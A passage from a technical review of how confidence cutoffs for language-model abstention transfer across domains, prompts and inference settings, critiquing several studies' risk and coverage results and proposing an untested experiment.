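| Source and new domain pooled | 32.7% | 33.7% | 35.8% | 38.6% | 41.7% |

Twenty-five labels alone are too few to set a cutoff, because a 10% error budget requires at least 29 answers without an error. Fifty labels give about the same coverage as the whole source dataset, and a hundred give nearly twice as much. Pooling the labels with the source data helps with 25 or 50 labels, but from 100 on it reduces coverage, because the harder source questions keep the cutoff stricter than ARC requires.

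The source cutoff made the model abstain more than necessary here because it was set on hard questions and applied to easier ones. A cutoff moved in the other direction risks letting through too many wrong answers. When Salem and colleagues set a cutoff on easy questions and applied it to hard ones, using another model's score to define difficulty, Qwen3-4B had a selective risk of 23.3%.

A third move, from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, gave zero coverage with every method. Coverage was also zero when Salem and colleagues used 500 labels from TriviaQA and no source data, so the models or their scores evidently could not meet the budget on TriviaQA with that much data, whether or not the cutoff was transferred. Salem and colleagues instead conclude that the two datasets are incompatible for transferring a cutoff.

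### A new prompt on the same questions

Salem and colleagues also tested the same ARC questions with a different prompt. When they switched from the default prompt to a step-by-step reasoning prompt, Qwen3-4B's selective risk at the old cutoff rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. They explain that reasoning spreads the model's probability more widely, which raises its uncertainty scores even on questions it gets right, and that the old cutoff is then too permissive.

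The explanation doesn't work as stated. The system answers only when uncertainty is below the cutoff, so higher scores make it answer less. If every score rose by the same amount, the old cutoff would simply act as a stricter one, and the risk would normally fall. That is what happened to the other two models:

| Model | Coverage, default prompt | Coverage, reasoning prompt | Risk, default prompt | Risk, reasoning prompt |
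|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.9% | 67.4% | 7.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 52.5% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.1% | 35.4% | 7.3% | 4.8% |

For Qwen3-4B, wrong answers rose from about 6% of all questions to about 14%, even though the system answered fewer questions. With a cutoff refitted to the new prompt, it answered 36.0% of questions with a risk of 6.7%. These figures imply that answers that passed the old cutoff but not the new one were wrong about 36% of the time. So the reasoning prompt must have produced many new errors with fairly low uncertainty scores. Either the model became less accurate overall or its scores stopped separating right answers from wrong ones, and the published figures don't show which.

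Salem and colleagues' explanation for Llama and Gemma has a similar problem. They suggest that reasoning concentrated the models' probability on the right answer. That should have raised coverage, but coverage fell by about 20 points in one model and 17 in the other.

Coverage fell in all three models, and the relative drop was smallest in Qwen3-4B, the one that failed. This is a problem for label-free methods, because a user who saw only the scores would have worried more about the two models that did not fail.

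Changing settings unrelated to wording can also make a cutoff unreliable. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the models and questions fixed and varied the temperature and the numerical precision of the weights. They built prediction sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, then tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro in one compressed, low-temperature configuration. The sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time across the models when they were calibrated in that same configuration. When they were calibrated in one of eleven others, the average was 63.9%.

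Changing the temperature can move an answer across a confidence cutoff without making it more likely to be right. Suppose two options have raw outputs that differ by 1. The leading option has a confidence of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5, so it passes a cutoff of 80% only at the lower temperature. The damage varied widely, and some combinations of model and dataset even produced sets that were larger than necessary.

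A change of prompt or setting is easier to correct for than a change of domain because the right answers to the source questions stay the same. The user can run those questions through the new configuration, grade the results with the old answer key and set a new cutoff. This step doesn't require labels from the new domain, though the next step may.

### A milder transfer between long answers

Cutoffs in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* transferred between datasets much better. They were chosen on LongFact, whose questions call for detailed answers on 38 subjects, and tested on FactScore, which asks for biographies. The achieved risk stayed broadly near the target, though less closely than on LongFact.

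This system edits individual claims rather than withholding whole answers. It breaks an answer into single claims, typically 50 or 60, and has the model rate its confidence in each. If a claim scores below the cutoff, the system replaces it with a vaguer one, such as a birth year instead of an exact birth date, and drops the claim only if no version scores high enough. A vaguer claim is easier to get right, so the system can reduce errors in a way that a multiple-choice system can't.

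The measure of success is also easier to meet. The rule for choosing the cutoff in effect limits marginal risk, the share of all original claims that are both kept and false, which is never higher than selective risk. The reported results are averages over five models, so low error in one model can offset high error in another, whereas Salem and colleagues counted how often each model exceeded its budget. The two datasets are also similar, since both ask for encyclopedic facts that the researchers checked against Wikipedia. The result is encouraging for shifts between datasets this similar, but it doesn't contradict the 47%.

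### Cutoffs certified on stand-in shifts

*SHIFT-JEV* (October 2026) is the most direct attempt to prepare a cutoff for unknown domains. Its language models choose from a numbered list of options. The source domain consists of news topics, film-review sentiment, yes-or-no reading questions and school science. The researchers added two labelled datasets as stand-ins for future shifts, one of science questions and one about emotions in short messages. They tested the cutoffs on nine other environments with three training runs each, for 27 tests in total.

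The researchers compared the model's highest option probability with a score learned by logistic regression, which also uses the entropy, the margin between the top two options and the number of options. They used half of the calibration data to fit the score and propose cutoffs, and the other half to certify those cutoffs, from the strictest to the most permissive. The budget was 10%.

| Score and data used for certification | Qwen3-0.6B: coverage | Average risk | Tests over budget | Qwen3-4B: coverage | Average risk | Tests over budget |
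|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, source and stand-ins pooled | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Learned score, pooled | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
| Learned score, source only | 35.4% | 5.3% | 4 of 27 | 61.2% | 6.6% | 6 of 27 |
| Learned score, stricter of the source and stand-in cutoffs | 35.0% | 5.2% | 3 of 27 | 52.0% | 3.6% | 2 of 27 |

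With pooled certification, the learned score exceeded the budget in 3 to 5 tests, compared with 5 to 15 for the highest probability. The learned score hardly improved the ranking within each environment. Its advantage seems to come from making scores comparable across tasks, because a probability of 0.5 means something different with 4 options than with 77. Kamath and colleagues had found the same problem with BERT.

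The rule in the last row looks best, but the researchers found it only after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation. The full system also applies a more cautious cutoff to unfamiliar inputs, but this had little effect because the stand-in cutoff was rarely stricter than the source cutoff.

The counts make all the rules look slightly better than they are, because a system that answers nothing can't exceed a budget. In simulated streams of questions from the first training run, the system using the pooled learned score answered nothing on two domain shifts with long lists of options. Abstaining was right, since the 5% most confident answers of Qwen3-0.6B on those datasets were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. The models did answer MMLU's exam questions, but the larger one got 16.0% of its answers wrong and exceeded the budget in every stream. Using a more cautious cutoff after an alarm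 reduced that only to 84% of streams. The 27 tests are also not all independent, because five of the nine environments are rearrangements of source tasks and the training runs share their test questions.

Cutoffs certified on source data alone could not meet the 5% budget from the running example. The full system found no usable cutoff in five of six runs. The certification half had 400 source questions, and the bound fell below 5% only when almost none of the answers were wrong.

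*SHIFT-JEV* also includes alarms that monitor the stream of questions for shifts. One of them, the predicted-label test, counts how often the model predicts each label in the last 50 answers and uses a chi-squared test to compare those counts with the ones from the source domain. When the researchers changed only the frequencies of the right answers, this test detected 95% of the shifts with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 questions. Alarms based on confidence or on the model's internal features detected at most 1%, because each question still looked ordinary. The predicted-label test's false-alarm rates were 6% and 10%, above the intended 5%.

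The test can detect label shifts that do little harm. Accuracy stayed high under these shifts, partly because sorting news is one of the easier source tasks. The alarm still helped in one case, with the larger model and an extreme imbalance, where the share of streams over budget fell from 20% to zero once the system switched to a stricter cutoff. The test needs a fixed list of labels, so it has no direct counterpart for open questions.

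The researchers also deleted the correct option from some source questions, so that every remaining answer was wrong, and left these questions out of the 27 tests. A perfect system would abstain on all of them, but the full system abstained on only 40% with the smaller model and 41% with the larger one. The larger model's three training runs gave 72%, 14% and 38%, so the 41% average means little.

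In the first run, the smaller model with the pooled learned score abstained on 33% of the questions whose right option was missing and on 39% of those whose options had only been reordered. The two sets of questions may not be identical, but there is no sign that removing the right option increased abstention. The check for unfamiliar inputs flagged none of these questions because it uses the question text, which had not changed. This could happen in deployment whenever a list of options goes out of date, for instance when a company adds a product but forgets to update its support system's menu.

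### From an estimate to a cutoff

None of these experiments uses an estimate of a language model's accuracy on a new domain to set a cutoff and then measures selective risk. The work on parsers and fine-tuned copies only estimates accuracy. Zollo and colleagues tested abstention without a shift. Salem and colleagues and *SHIFT-JEV* measured selective risk under shift, but they set their cutoffs using graded answers.

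The missing experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could calibrate a score by agreement on a few hundred ungraded questions from a new domain, choose the lowest cutoff at which the answered questions have an average calibrated confidence of at least 95%, and only then grade the answers. Repeating this over many domains would show how often the error rate on answered questions stays within 5%, and whether the failures occur mostly where the model repeats the same wrong answer.

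Such a test would also have to use open questions. Salem and colleagues and *SHIFT-JEV* counted budget violations only on multiple-choice questions, and their models had at most 8 billion parameters. A language model answering multiple-choice questions works as a classifier, so a resemblance to image results is least surprising there. The long-answer transfer experiment included GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, but it covered one pair of datasets and reported the risk as an average over models.
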